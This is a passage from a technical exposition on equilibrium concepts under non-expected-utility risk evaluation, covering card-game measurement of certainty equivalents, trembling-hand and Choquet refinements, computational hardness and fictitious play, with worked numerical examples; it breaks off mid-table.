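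If r = 0, the logarithm of the odds that Row takes the card is λΦ[X]. Suppose Row has λ = 0.5 and values lotteries by K_a with a = −0.1. Row then takes 1 over 0 with probability 0.62 in the first test game, from which we can calculate λ, and takes the card from the deck of 0 and 10 over nothing with probability 0.87. The odds of taking the card are 6.7 to 1, and dividing their logarithm, 1.90, by λ gives the certainty equivalent, 3.80. A risk-neutral Row with the same λ would take the card with probability 0.92. We could also find the certainty equivalent by raising r until Row takes the card exactly half of the time, which happens at r = 3.80 for any nonzero λ.

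This construction also doesn't require a functional at the start. It works in any *ordinal quantal response equilibrium* (ordinal-QRE), a combination of strategies in which every action has positive probability and each action is at least as likely as any action whose lottery its own dominates or equals.

Any solution concept that satisfies distribution-monotonicity and anonymity and permits bracketing contains either only ordinal-Nash equilibria or only ordinal-QREs. Which kind it contains depends on whether players ever use an action that pays less than another whatever the others do. If they sometimes do, combining games like those in the first test shows that every action has positive probability and that actions with identical lotteries are equally likely.

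The other case is harder, because players who avoid actions that are dominated against everything might still use one that is dominated only at the opponents' actual mixture. Sandomirskiy and colleagues rule this out with another variant of matching pennies.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |

For any pair of strategies in this game, at least one player sometimes uses an action whose best and worst payoffs are both lower than those of the other action. For example, if both players mix, Bottom gives Row −1 or 1, while Top gives 0 or 2. If Row always plays Top and Column always plays Left, Column gets 0 but would get 1 by switching.

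Now add a choice between 0.5 and 0, in which players always take the 0.5. Call the worse action together with the 0.5 plan B, and the better action together with the 0 plan A. B has positive probability, and A never occurs. All payoffs in the table are whole numbers, so A still has higher best and worst payoffs than B, although its lottery may not dominate B's. Suppose that in some other game the same player can choose Y or Z, and Y's lottery dominates Z's. If we combine enough copies of all these games, "Y and A throughout" dominates "Z and B throughout". The first plan has probability zero because A never occurs, so the second must too. Since B has positive probability, the player never chooses Z.

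### From the test games to every other game

So far Φ only describes behavior in games that an analyst designed. To show that it also determines behavior in other games, Sandomirskiy and colleagues again combine the two kinds of game. Suppose that Column mixes evenly in the game with Top and Bottom from the first section. Top then gives Row an even chance of 0 or 10, which Row values at 3.80 in the card game, and Bottom pays a sure 5. Now add the card game with r = 4 and ε = 0.01, in which Row always trades. Choosing Top and trading pays the lottery plus 4 and at most another 0.10. This is dominated by choosing Bottom and keeping, which pays the lottery plus 5. Since Row never keeps, the dominating plan has probability zero, so the dominated plan must too. Row always trades, so Row can't play Top. Row's behavior in the card game therefore determines Row's choice in a different game, without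 any assumption that Row has consistent preferences.

When both actions yield lotteries, the proof adds two card games, one for each lottery. For logit players, it adds two of the simpler games. Suppose Row's actions in some game yield X and Y. Choosing X in that game and the card for Y in an added game gives the same total as choosing Y in that game and the card for X in an added game. Row is equally likely to choose either plan, so the odds of the first action over the second are exp(λΦ[X]) to exp(λΦ[Y]).

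A finite deck can represent only rational probabilities, but equilibrium mixtures are often irrational. In the best-response equilibrium of the game with Top and Bottom, a Row with K_a and a = −0.1 is indifferent when Column plays Left with probability about 0.62246. At this mixture, Top is slightly better than a 100-card deck with 62 tens, which is worth 4.97, and slightly worse than one with 63 tens, which is worth 5.08. Top's value therefore lies between 4.97 and 5.08. Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that, for every monotone additive statistic, such bounds converge to a single value as the decks grow.

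The card game also completes the previous section's argument about bonuses, which assumed that Column mixes evenly. Let V be Row's value for the cards 0 and 10, and give Row a bonus of 10 whenever Column picks the second position. The bonus depends only on Column's action, so under strategic invariance Row's choices don't change. If Row puts the 10 first and keeps the payment, the total is a sure 10. If Row trades, the total is r plus an even chance of 0 or 10, which is worth about r + V. When r is just below V, Row keeps the payment, so 2V must be at most about 10. When r is just above V, Row trades, so 2V must be at least about 10. Both hold only if V = 5, the risk-neutral value.

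### Measuring real players

These results show that a full set of equilibrium predictions would determine the functional. But recovering the weights μ requires the values of infinitely many lotteries. Any finite number of decks leaves many candidates, so an experimenter estimating the functional from play has to assume a family with a few parameters.

The decks can be large. Option B in the Allais choices needs 100 cards, of which ten show 500 million, 89 show 100 million and one shows 0. Row can lay these out in about 1.6 × 10^15 distinguishable orders. Choosing ε also involves a trade-off between incentive and precision. At ε = 0.01, a Row who trades has only 0.10 to gain from a better order of the cards 0 and 10 and may not bother. At ε = 0.1 the incentive is larger but the measurement is coarser. Unless we assume more about the functional, we can conclude from a threshold of 3.31 only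 that the certainty equivalent lies between 3.31 and 4.31.

Noise makes λ hard to estimate precisely. For the logit player above, suppose we estimate λ from 100 choices between 1 and 0, and then observe 100 choices between the card and nothing. The certainty equivalent of 3.80 then has a standard error of about 1.7. If we instead offer r = 4, where the player is almost equally likely to choose either option, 100 choices reduce the standard error to about 0.4, because errors in λ hardly matter there. This method is also safer if λ varies with the stakes. In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber found little support for logit equilibrium's predictions about how behavior changes with the size of payoffs. A model that lets players differ fitted their data significantly better. An experimenter who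 multiplied the cards by ten and kept the old λ could therefore mistake a change in noise for a risk attitude.

Row and Column may also fail to treat each round as a separate game. Bland, in *How Many Games Are We Playing?*, had subjects play two Volunteer's Dilemmas at the same time, games in which each player would rather leave a costly task to someone else, and added the earnings together. Aggregate play didn't fit the assumption that everybody treats the games separately or the assumption that everybody considers them jointly. Whether a player considers rounds jointly matters if she has √x utility, because her value for a deck then depends on what she expects to earn in other rounds, but it doesn't matter if she has an additive statistic.

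More basically, people in Column's position may not choose uniformly. The card game resembles hide-and-seek, because Row hides the low cards and Column looks for them. *Fatal attraction*, by Crawford and Nagore Iriberri, re-examines experiments on such games by Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and others, in which labels made some hiding places stand out and subjects deviated systematically from equilibrium in response. If Column picked the first position 60 percent of the time and Row noticed, the payment would be worth 4.77 instead of 3.80 to a Row with K_a and a = −0.1. An observer who assumed uniform picks would then think Row less cautious than Row is. The experimenter could let a computer pick the position, but this turns the game into an ordinary choice between a lottery and a sure sum, and people may treat uncertainty about an opponent differently from uncertainty about a lottery.

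Concern for the other player could also cause error. Boylan and Grant (2008), in *Incorporating fairness in generalized games of matching pennies*, found that subjects systematically chose strategies that gave both players higher average payoffs than Nash equilibrium. Existing models of altruism didn't explain this, and of the main models only quantal response equilibrium predicted it, so apparent kindness in such games may be the result of noisy choices.

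But even slight altruism would be a serious problem for the card game, because Row's incentive to make Column draw high cards shrinks with ε. Suppose ε = 0.01 and Row is risk-neutral but minds each unit that Column loses as much as losing 0.05 herself. If Row trades and Column draws the 10, Row gains 0.10 in money but minds Column's loss as much as losing 0.50. Row would therefore rather have Column draw the 0. With r = 9.5, the game then has an equilibrium like the one at ε = 0. Column always picks the first position, and Row is equally likely to put the 10 first and keep the payment or to put the 0 first and trade. Both are worth 9.5 to Row. The measured value would be 9.5 for a gamble that Row values at 5 when Column's losses are not involved. To avoid this, the experimenter has to keep ε above the weight that Row gives to Column's losses, but the theory requires ε to shrink to zero.

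## Which equilibria survive small mistakes

Many games have several equilibria with very different outcomes, and some of these hold only if each player is certain that the other won't make a mistake. In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed a test to rule these out. Suppose that players occasionally choose actions they did not intend, so that every action has some positive probability. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if each player's equilibrium strategy remains a best reply to at least one pattern of such mistakes as their probabilities shrink to zero.

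Selten assumed expected utility, but the definition also works for any evaluation functional that players apply to each action separately. Every action that a player uses in equilibrium must then have the highest value against the opponents' slightly perturbed strategies, as well as against their intended ones. The results below for general functionals, including those for the stag hunt, follow from this definition but do not come from a published source.

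An alternative definition sets a minimum probability for every action, looks for equilibria in which players exceed the minimum only for their best actions, and lets the minimums shrink to zero. Under action-by-action evaluation, the two definitions select the same equilibria, because a player's own mistakes don't affect how she ranks her actions. This argument fails under whole-lottery evaluation, where her mistakes do affect the ranking. In a related setting, Wolpert found in *Trembling hand perfection for mixed quantal/best response equilibria* (2009) that two popular types of trembling-hand perfection can differ when some players best respond and others follow a quantal response rule.

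### When a perfect equilibrium exists

If the functionals are continuous, every finite game has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. When each player must play every action with some minimum probability, her best replies are all the ways of dividing the remaining probability among her best actions. Any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, so Kakutani's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. As the minimums shrink to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges, and by continuity its limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

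The last step can fail if the functional puts weight on the minimum or maximum payoff. In the earlier variant of matching pennies, Top pays Row 3 against Left and 0 against Right, while Bottom pays −2 against Left and 1 against Right. Suppose Row values a lottery at half its minimum plus half its mean. If Column sometimes plays Left by mistake, Row avoids the −2 by playing Top as often as possible, and Column then plays Right as often as possible. Top with Right therefore survives as the limit when the mistakes vanish, but it is not an equilibrium, because Row prefers Bottom when Column is certain to play Right.

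Carbonell-Nicolau (2011), in *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, proved that perfect equilibria exist in a class of games with discontinuous payoffs. The example above has the payoffs of an ordinary finite game, and only Row's valuation is discontinuous.

### Weakly dominated actions

An action is weakly dominated if another action never pays less and sometimes pays more. A Nash equilibrium can include such an action if opponents never make the choices against which it pays less. Mistakes give every choice positive probability, so the better action's lottery strictly dominates the other's. When players evaluate lotteries with a strictly monotone functional, they therefore prefer the better action, and no perfect equilibrium includes a weakly dominated one. Monotone additive statistics are strictly monotone unless all their weight lies on the minimum and the maximum.

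A functional that ignores part of the distribution can let a weakly dominated action through. Suppose Row averages the worst 80 percent of cases in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Column plays Right only by mistake. If this happens less than 20 percent of the time, the worst 80 percent of cases pay Row 1 under either action, so Row is willing to play Top. Top with Left is therefore trembling-hand perfect, even though Bottom weakly dominates Top. If Bottom instead always paid 1 and Top paid 0 against Right, Row would reject Top, because the worst 80 percent of cases include rare losses but exclude rare gains.

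In two-player games under expected utility, an equilibrium is perfect whenever neither player's strategy is weakly dominated, even by a mixed strategy. This is no longer true if a player puts weight on the minimum payoff. The following game comes from *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in normal form games* (Rothe, 2010).

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
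| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Top with Left is an equilibrium, and neither action is weakly dominated. A risk-neutral Row keeps playing Top if Column's mistakes lead to Center at least as often as to Right. A Row with K_a and a = −1 keeps playing Top if Center is at least 2.72 times as likely as Right. But if Row puts any fixed weight on the minimum, the possibility of getting 0 lowers Top's value by more than rare mistakes toward Center can raise it. Row then switches to Bottom, so Top with Left is not perfect.

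### A stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but each has a safe alternative.

| | Hunt | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 4, 4 | 0, 1.8 |
| **Safe** | 1.8, 0 | 1.8, 1.8 |

Both players hunting and both playing safe are pure equilibria, so they exist for every monotone functional. If the functional is continuous, small enough mistakes can't reverse the players' strict preferences for these actions, so both equilibria are also trembling-hand perfect. Risk attitudes affect how large the mistakes can be before a player prefers to switch. The table shows how likely the partner must be to hunt for hunting to be worth as much as the sure 1.8. The parameters are the ones from the first section unless the table gives other values.

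| Functional | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.450 |
| K_a with a = −0.1 | 0.4997 |
| Rank-dependent utility | 0.529 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.549 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 0.560 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.623 |
| Expected utility with u(x) = √x | 0.671 |
| K_a with a = −1 | 0.850 |

Joint hunting can therefore withstand mistakes of up to 55 percent if the players are risk-neutral, but only up to 15 percent if they have K_a with a = −1.

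John Harsanyi and Selten proposed *risk dominance* as a way to choose between two such equilibria. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is better against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Joint hunting is risk dominant if the probability in the table is below one half, so it is risk dominant for risk-neutral players but not for players with K_a and a = −1. At even odds, hunting has an expected payoff of 2, but these cautious players value it at 0.675.

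Their general definition multiplies the two players' losses from deviating alone from each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In money, a player loses 2.2 by leaving joint hunting and 1.8 by leaving the safe equilibrium. With the utility function −exp(−x), which ranks lotteries the same way as K_a with a = −1, the losses are 0.147 and 0.835. Risk dominance therefore switches from joint hunting to the safe equilibrium, as it does when the actions are compared at even odds. The comparison at even odds also works for functionals that no utility scale can represent.

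For players with K_a, risk dominance also depends on the stakes. If all payoffs are divided by ten, a player with a = −1 behaves like one with a = −0.1 at the original stakes, and joint hunting is barely risk dominant.

### Hunters who look at the worst case

If two players judge each action only by its lowest possible payoff, hunting is worth 4 to each when the partner is certain to hunt, and 0 when there is any chance that the partner won't. Joint hunting is a strict equilibrium for these players, but they abandon it under any tremble, however small.

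If a player instead puts weight w on the minimum payoff and the rest on the mean payoff, hunting is worth 4(1 − w)q when the partner hunts with probability q, for any q strictly between 0 and 1. As q approaches 1, this value approaches 4(1 − w), so joint hunting survives small trembles if w is below 0.55. Hunting is a best response only if q is at least 0.45/(1 − w), which exceeds one half once w is above 0.1. For w between 0.1 and 0.55, joint hunting is therefore trembling-hand perfect, but the safe equilibrium is risk dominant. Changing the stakes doesn't affect these limits.

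Weight on the maximum payoff can instead make the safe equilibrium fail the test. If a player puts weight v on the maximum and the rest on the mean, any small chance that the partner will hunt makes hunting worth slightly more than 4v. The safe equilibrium therefore fails if v is 0.45 or more.

### Doubts about the opponent's rationality

Rothe arrives at nearly the same formula from a different starting point. A rational player believes that the opponent is rational with probability 1 − ε but has no theory of what a non-rational opponent would do. *Choquet expected utility*, which David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, allows for such ignorance because a player's degrees of belief need not add up to one. With complete ignorance and an aversion to uncertainty, the player expects the worst from a non-rational opponent. An action is therefore worth

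(1 − ε) × its expected payoff against a rational opponent + ε × its minimum payoff.

In a *Choquet-Nash equilibrium*, both players maximize this value. *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in extensive games* defends the assumption of complete ignorance. It argues that a theory that classifies some strategies as rational implies that all others are non-rational, so beliefs about non-rational opponents shouldn't exclude any of those other strategies.

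Here ε corresponds to w, but the minimum covers all of the opponent's actions, including those with probability zero, so the value doesn't jump when an action's probability rises from zero. The minimum term adds a fixed amount to each action's payoff. A Choquet-Nash equilibrium is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game with adjusted payoffs, and one always exists.

Rothe measures a Nash equilibrium's robustness by the largest ε at which it is still a Choquet-Nash equilibrium. If payoffs are treated as utilities, this value in the stag hunt is 0.55 for joint hunting and 1 for the safe equilibrium. Joint hunting is therefore less robust, even though it has higher payoffs and is risk dominant. Rothe gives a game with the same pattern, with values of 0.8 and 1.

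Players never use strictly dominated actions in a Choquet-Nash equilibrium, but they can't fully rely on their opponents to avoid them. In one of Rothe's games, Column has a strictly dominant action, against which Top gives Row a payoff of 1 and Bottom gives 0. If Column plays anything else, Top gives Row −99 and Bottom still gives 0. Iterated elimination predicts Top, but Row plays it only if ε is at most 1 percent.

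Letting ε shrink to zero gives two refinements of Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is *uncertainty aversion perfect* if it is the limit of Choquet-Nash equilibria, and *strictly* so if it is itself a Choquet-Nash equilibrium for small positive ε. In the first section's game, where Top pays Row 10 or 0 and Bottom always pays 5, the half-and-half equilibrium meets only the weaker condition. For any positive ε, Row prefers Bottom against an even mixture because Bottom's minimum payoff is higher. To keep Row indifferent, Column has to play Left with probability 0.5/(1 − ε), which is about 0.505 when ε is 1 percent and approaches one half as ε shrinks. The game has no other Nash equilibrium, so it has no strictly uncertainty aversion perfect equilibrium. Rothe proves that an uncertainty aversion perfect equilibrium always exists.

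In an earlier paper, Rothe applied the minimum to a player's whole mixture instead of to each action. The two definitions lead to different predictions in a zero-sum game where Top gives Row 0 against Left and 2 against Right, and Bottom gives 2 and 1. Playing Top one third of the time guarantees Row an average of 4/3, although the minimums of the two actions are only 0 and 1. Under the earlier definition, this mixture is the best choice against both rational and non-rational opponents, so the Nash equilibrium holds for every ε. Under the later definition, Row switches from the mixture to Bottom at any positive ε.

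### How the two tests differ

Trembling-hand perfection keeps a player's functional fixed and makes the opponent's mistakes rarer. Rothe's refinements reduce the weight that a player gives to the worst case. An equilibrium can pass either test and fail the other, as another of Rothe's games helps to show.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

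Bottom weakly dominates Top, so Top with Left is not trembling-hand perfect for risk-neutral players. It is still a Choquet-Nash equilibrium for every ε up to one half. Row expects 2 from a rational Column under either action, and both actions have a minimum payoff of 0, so Row is indifferent between them. If we deleted Center, which Column would never choose on purpose, Bottom's minimum would rise to 1 and Row would reject Top at any positive ε.

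The opposite happens in the earlier game where Top gives Row 1, 2 or 0 and Bottom always gives 1. For risk-neutral players, Top with Left is trembling-hand perfect. It is even *proper*, which means that it survives when mistakes that lose a player more are much less likely than mistakes that lose less. This is because Center and Right reduce Column's payoff by the same amount. But Top's minimum payoff is lower than Bottom's, so Row rejects Top for any positive ε, and the equilibrium is not uncertainty aversion perfect.

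### Surprising moves

When players move in turn, an unexpected move can reveal that the opponent isn't rational. Suppose a rational opponent would make the observed move with probability α. The updating rule in Rothe's earlier paper then gives the opponent a probability of being rational equal to

(1 − ε)α / ((1 − ε)α + ε).

Bayes' rule would give this result if a non-rational opponent were certain to make the move. If α is zero, the player concludes that the opponent is not rational and from then on guards against the worst case. In a *perfect Choquet equilibrium*, players choose optimally given these beliefs whenever they move.

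For example, suppose Column can leave before the game with the −99 payoff begins, and leaving is Column's strictly dominant choice. If Column stays, Row infers that Column is not rational and plays Bottom, however small ε was at the start. Under subgame perfection, Row would still expect Column to play the dominant action in the remaining game, and would choose Top.

### Other work on refinements without expected utility

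Crawford extended subgame perfection to equilibrium in beliefs and proved that such an equilibrium exists. He noted that other refinements might be extended in a similar way using his convexified games, but left this for future work. For players who are strictly averse to mixing, the action-by-action test above is a natural candidate for a refinement, since their beliefs concern only definite actions.

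The most direct extension of Selten's idea concerns players who don't know how likely each mistake is. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *Trembles in extensive games with ambiguity averse players*, represent the possible mistakes by sets of probability distributions and assume that players maximize their worst expected payoff over these sets. They propose three definitions of equilibrium and prove existence for two of them. They find that ambiguity aversion can change behavior even if slight mistakes are the only source of ambiguity. For example, in the game where Top pays 1, 2 or 0, suppose Row knows only that the total chance of a mistake is at most δ. In the worst case, this chance is δ and every mistake leads to Right. Top is then worth 1 − δ, which is less than the sure 1 from Bottom, however small δ is.

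In *Irrationality and ambiguity in extensive games*, Stauber treats deviations from equilibrium as a sign of irrationality, as Rothe does, and describes irrational players by sets of strategies. The resulting equilibria are always Nash equilibria but can fail to satisfy other refinements.

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) gives up continuity instead of independence. Each player has a ranked list of theories about how the opponents will play, and uses a lower-ranked theory only to break ties. Perfect and proper equilibria correspond to different restrictions on these lists. In the stag hunt, a player whose highest-ranked theory is that the partner will hunt also hunts, because 4 exceeds 1.8 and there is no tie to break. By contrast, a player who looks only at the minimum payoff chooses based on the remote possibility that the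 partner will not hunt.

### Refinements that permit bracketing

A refinement discards some equilibria, so when two unrelated games are combined into one, it may rule out playing them independently. According to Sandomirskiy and colleagues, trembling-hand perfect equilibria permit this independent play, called bracketing, and so do the Nash equilibria with the highest total payoff. If two equilibria each have the highest total in their own game, playing both independently gives the highest total in the combined game.

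One equilibrium Pareto-dominates another if it makes nobody worse off and somebody better off. Discarding every Pareto-dominated equilibrium does not permit bracketing. Suppose two players play two games, and in each game they earn nothing unless they choose the same action.

| | Both choose A | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Game 2** | 1, 4 | 2, 1 |

Neither of these equilibria Pareto-dominates the other within each game. In the composite, however, choosing B twice gives each player 3, while choosing A twice gives each player 5, so the refinement keeps B in each game separately but rules it out in the composite. Sandomirskiy and colleagues regard this as a weakness of their approach, because Pareto optimality is often a desirable criterion.

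Selecting the equilibria with the lowest entropy, meaning the least randomness, also fails to permit bracketing, in which players treat each game separately. In two simultaneous games of matching pennies, the equilibrium in which each player uses one coin toss for both games has lower entropy than independent play, so this refinement discards independent play. Selecting the equilibria with the highest entropy permits bracketing.

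Trembling-hand perfection still permits bracketing if players respond to a monotone additive statistic instead of the mean. Suppose an equilibrium of each of two games survives some sequence of mistakes. If players make these mistakes independently in the two games, the value of a pair of actions is the sum of the two actions' values, so a pair of best replies is also a best reply in the composite game. Sandomirskiy and colleagues leave open which refinements permit bracketing, and note that refinements of logit equilibrium have been studied less than those of Nash equilibrium.

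## Computing and learning equilibria under nonlinear evaluation

Even if a game has an equilibrium, it may be hard to compute, and players who only react to each other's past choices may never reach it. How hard these problems are depends largely on whether players count their own randomization as risk.

Fiat and Papadimitriou classify functionals by how they value a player's own mixing. A functional is convex in the probabilities if a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of its parts' values, and concave if it is never worth less. It is strictly convex if a mixture of two different lotteries is always worth less than that average. Fiat and Papadimitriou call players with convex functionals risk-averse, although aversion to mixing differs from ordinary risk aversion.

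### Why almost no game has a mixed equilibrium

If Row evaluates lotteries with a strictly convex functional, Row has the same aversion to mixing that rules out an equilibrium in Crawford's game. Row is willing to mix two actions only if both yield the same distribution of money, as they can in that game when r = 1.

That can't happen if all of Row's payoffs are different. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution are all different with probability one, so almost no game has a mixed equilibrium between such players. Tiny random errors in how players read the payoff table would also eliminate any mixed equilibrium that existed. In large random games, the probability of a pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, so roughly 37 percent of these games have no equilibrium. Even an approximate equilibrium may not exist. Fiat and Papadimitriou note that, for a suitable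 r, some player in Crawford's game can always gain about 10 percent of the total value by switching.

The main example, mean minus variance, isn't quite strictly convex, because the value of a mixture of two lotteries with the same mean is just the average of their values. But players could then mix in equilibrium only if all the actions each player mixes had the same mean and the same variance. This gives twice as many equations as there are probabilities to adjust, so such an equilibrium almost never exists when payoffs are random.

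The argument depends on whole-lottery evaluation. Under action-by-action evaluation, mixing equally good actions costs nothing, and continuous functionals again guarantee an equilibrium.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

When players evaluate whole lotteries with strictly convex functionals, a typical game can have only pure equilibria, so a computer can easily find any that exist by checking each cell of the payoff table. The hard cases are the exceptional games in which different actions can yield the same lottery.

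Fiat and Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium is NP-complete when players use mean minus variance. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems efficiently in every case. The proof turns a logical formula into a game that has an equilibrium exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's n variables satisfies every clause. Each clause requires at least one of three statements, such as "x is true" or "y is false", to hold.

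Each player can choose a statement that a variable is true or false, a clause of the formula, or one of two actions from a version of Crawford's game. If an assignment satisfies the formula, both players can choose its n statements with equal probability in equilibrium. The payoffs resemble rock-paper-scissors, so each of these statements yields the same lottery, and mixing among them leaves a player no worse off. If the assignment violates a clause, a player gains by choosing that clause. If no assignment satisfies the formula, only Crawford's game remains, and it has no equilibrium.

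The result also holds for a player who judges a gamble by the amount she gets with at least 95 percent probability, or by the average of its highest and lowest possible payoffs. Under the second rule, Crawford's game doesn't even have a correlated equilibrium.

Concave functionals avoid these problems. For example, if players value a lottery at its mean plus its variance, every game has an equilibrium. Finding one is about as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium if a computer can efficiently solve each player's own optimization problem. Both tasks belong to PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but that no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case.

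### Equilibria that are easy to compute

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, combined risk aversion with noisy choice and obtained equilibria that can be computed efficiently. Their players are averse only to the randomness that opponents introduce. The main results use what they call aggregate risk aversion, in which a player first averages her payoffs over her own mixture, separately for each opponent action, and then applies the risk functional to the resulting lottery. They also study action-by-action evaluation.

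Suppose Top pays Row 10 against Left and 0 against Right, Bottom pays the reverse, and Column mixes evenly. Using K_a with a = −0.1, Row values each action at 3.80. An even mixture is also worth 3.80 under both whole-lottery and action-by-action evaluation. Under aggregate evaluation it is worth 5, because it averages 5 against each of Left and Right, which hedges against Column's choice. Dekel and colleagues' second view, in which the player's own draw comes last, allows similar hedging.

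The functionals are convex risk measures, which one can describe as the outcome of a contest with an imaginary adversary. If the opponents' actual mixture is π, a lottery is worth the minimum over all distributions p of

(average payoff under p) + (1/τ) × D(p, π),

where D penalizes the adversary for moving p away from π, and a higher τ makes the player more cautious. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, this formula gives K_a with a = −τ. For an even chance of 0 or 10 and τ = 0.1, the adversary lowers the chance of 10 to 27 percent. The average payoff is then 2.69 and the penalty term adds 1.11, which gives 3.80.

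Risk aversion alone doesn't make equilibria easy to compute. It can remove the structure that makes zero-sum games easy to solve, because a single change in strategy may now benefit both players. Mazumdar and colleagues therefore also assume that players make errors. Each player maximizes the value above minus ε times a penalty that rises as her choice becomes less random. With one commonly used penalty function, this gives the logit rule with λ = 1/ε. The resulting equilibrium is called a *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium*.

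For two players, a simple sufficient condition is

ε₁τ₁ × ε₂τ₂ ≥ 1.

It applies to two combinations of penalty and noise: the Kullback–Leibler penalty with a logarithmic cost of avoiding any action, and the reversed Kullback–Leibler penalty with the logit rule. More noise and more caution both make the requirement easier to meet. Suppose two identical players use the second combination. With τ = 0.1, each values an even chance of 0 or 10 at 3.87. Given two sure payoffs that differ by 5, each must be noisy enough that the odds of choosing the better one are at most 1.65 to 1. With τ = 1, the players are more cautious and value the gamble at only 1.33, so the odds can be as high as 148 to 1.

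The condition doesn't include the payoffs because they cancel in the proof. The proof treats the two imaginary adversaries as players, which makes a four-player game. Each adversary gains from the payoff table what the corresponding original player loses, so only the noise and risk terms remain when the proof adds up all four objectives. If the noise is large enough relative to the risk terms, the average of the players' strategies over time approaches an equilibrium under *no-regret learning*, in which each player's average result approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The sufficient conditions are stricter in games with more players or with action-by-action evaluation.

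The guarantee doesn't cover the natural combination of K_a with the logit rule, a special case of the logit version of statistic response equilibrium. As an opponent's action becomes rare, the Kullback–Leibler penalty becomes too strongly curved for any finite amount of logit noise to offset. Equilibria still exist in this case, but the theorem gives no efficient way to find them.

Mazumdar and colleagues tested the theory on 13 two-by-two games from earlier laboratory experiments. For each game, they found parameters in the tractable range that reproduce average play to within 1 percent. This is weak evidence for the model, because each game provides only two observed frequencies and the model has four free parameters. They also computed equilibria for two artificial agents crossing a six-by-six grid beside a cliff, where each agent is more likely to slip when the other is close. With one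 set of parameters, one agent took a longer route away from the cliff and the other kept out of its way without reaching its own goal. With another set, both reached their goals by a riskier path, and one waited in a corner for the other to pass.

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025) published a later version as *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*. The original theorem finds an equilibrium but doesn't show that it is unique. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives conditions on caution and noise under which a two-player game has a single equilibrium that changes only gradually with the payoffs. Under further conditions, its learning algorithm also converges in games that continue indefinitely.

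### Other risk-averse equilibria

Ali Yekkehkhany, Timothy Murray and Rakesh Nagi use the name *risk-averse equilibrium* for a different concept, intended for games that people play only once or a few times. Each player chooses the action most likely to turn out best for her. In the first section's game, where Top pays 10 or 0 and Bottom always pays 5, Row is therefore indifferent when Column plays Left half the time. She would still be indifferent if Top's prize were 1,000, because only the chance of beating 5 matters. The concept doesn't assign each lottery its own value, since it evaluates each action against the alternatives.

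Oliver Slumbers and colleagues use the same name for an equilibrium between players who trade off mean against variance. They propose a learning procedure for finding it, but Liang and colleagues point out that play may not converge. If it does, the limit is such an equilibrium.

### Fictitious play and single crossing

In *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the opponent will act according to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, and chooses a best reply. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs. When players maximize expected payoffs, these frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games, in two-by-two games, and in nearly all games where one player has two actions. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1963 that the frequencies can cycle forever when both players have three actions.

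Liang and colleagues replace the expected payoff with a general functional, applied to each action separately. If q is the frequency of Left, Row's choice depends on the *advantage function*

d(q) = value of Top − value of Bottom.

Row plays Top when d(q) is positive and Bottom when it is negative. The size of the advantage doesn't matter.

The advantage function has the *single-crossing property* if Row strictly prefers one action at low q, is indifferent at one point or over an interval, and strictly prefers the other action at higher q. If Row is indifferent at only one point, a risk-neutral player in a slightly different game would make the same choices. For example, a Row with K_a and a = −0.1 switches from Bottom to Top at q = 0.622 in the first section's game, as does a risk-neutral Row whose sure payoff from Bottom is 6.22 instead of 5. Given the same history, the two always make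 the same choice. The classical proof of convergence therefore still applies if both players' advantage functions have the single-crossing property and each player is indifferent at only one point.

Many functionals have the property in every two-by-two game where neither action is best against both of the opponent's actions. They include K_a with negative a, and rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory with continuous, strictly increasing weighting functions. Mean minus variance also has it, because the advantage is at most quadratic in q, and a quadratic with opposite signs at 0 and 1 crosses zero exactly once in between.

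Conditional value-at-risk can make Row indifferent between two actions over a range of Column's frequencies. Suppose Top pays 1 against Left and 0 against Right, Bottom pays the reverse, and Row values each action by its average payoff in the worst fifth of cases. Both actions are then worth 0 whenever Column plays Left with a frequency between 0.2 and 0.8. If both players are indifferent over such a range, any pair of frequencies within the two ranges is an equilibrium. Play still converges if each player always breaks ties in the same way, but the limit can depend on which action each player chooses when indifferent.

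Mean minus semivariance, which penalizes only outcomes below the mean, violates the property and makes the advantage cubic in q. Criteria that include skewness and kurtosis can also violate it.

### A game with three mixed equilibria

Suppose Row values a lottery at its mean or at 2 plus the average of its worse half, whichever is lower. Liang and colleagues use this functional and the following payoffs for Row to show that single crossing can fail. Adding payoffs for a risk-neutral Column completes the game.

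| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 0 | 0, 1 |
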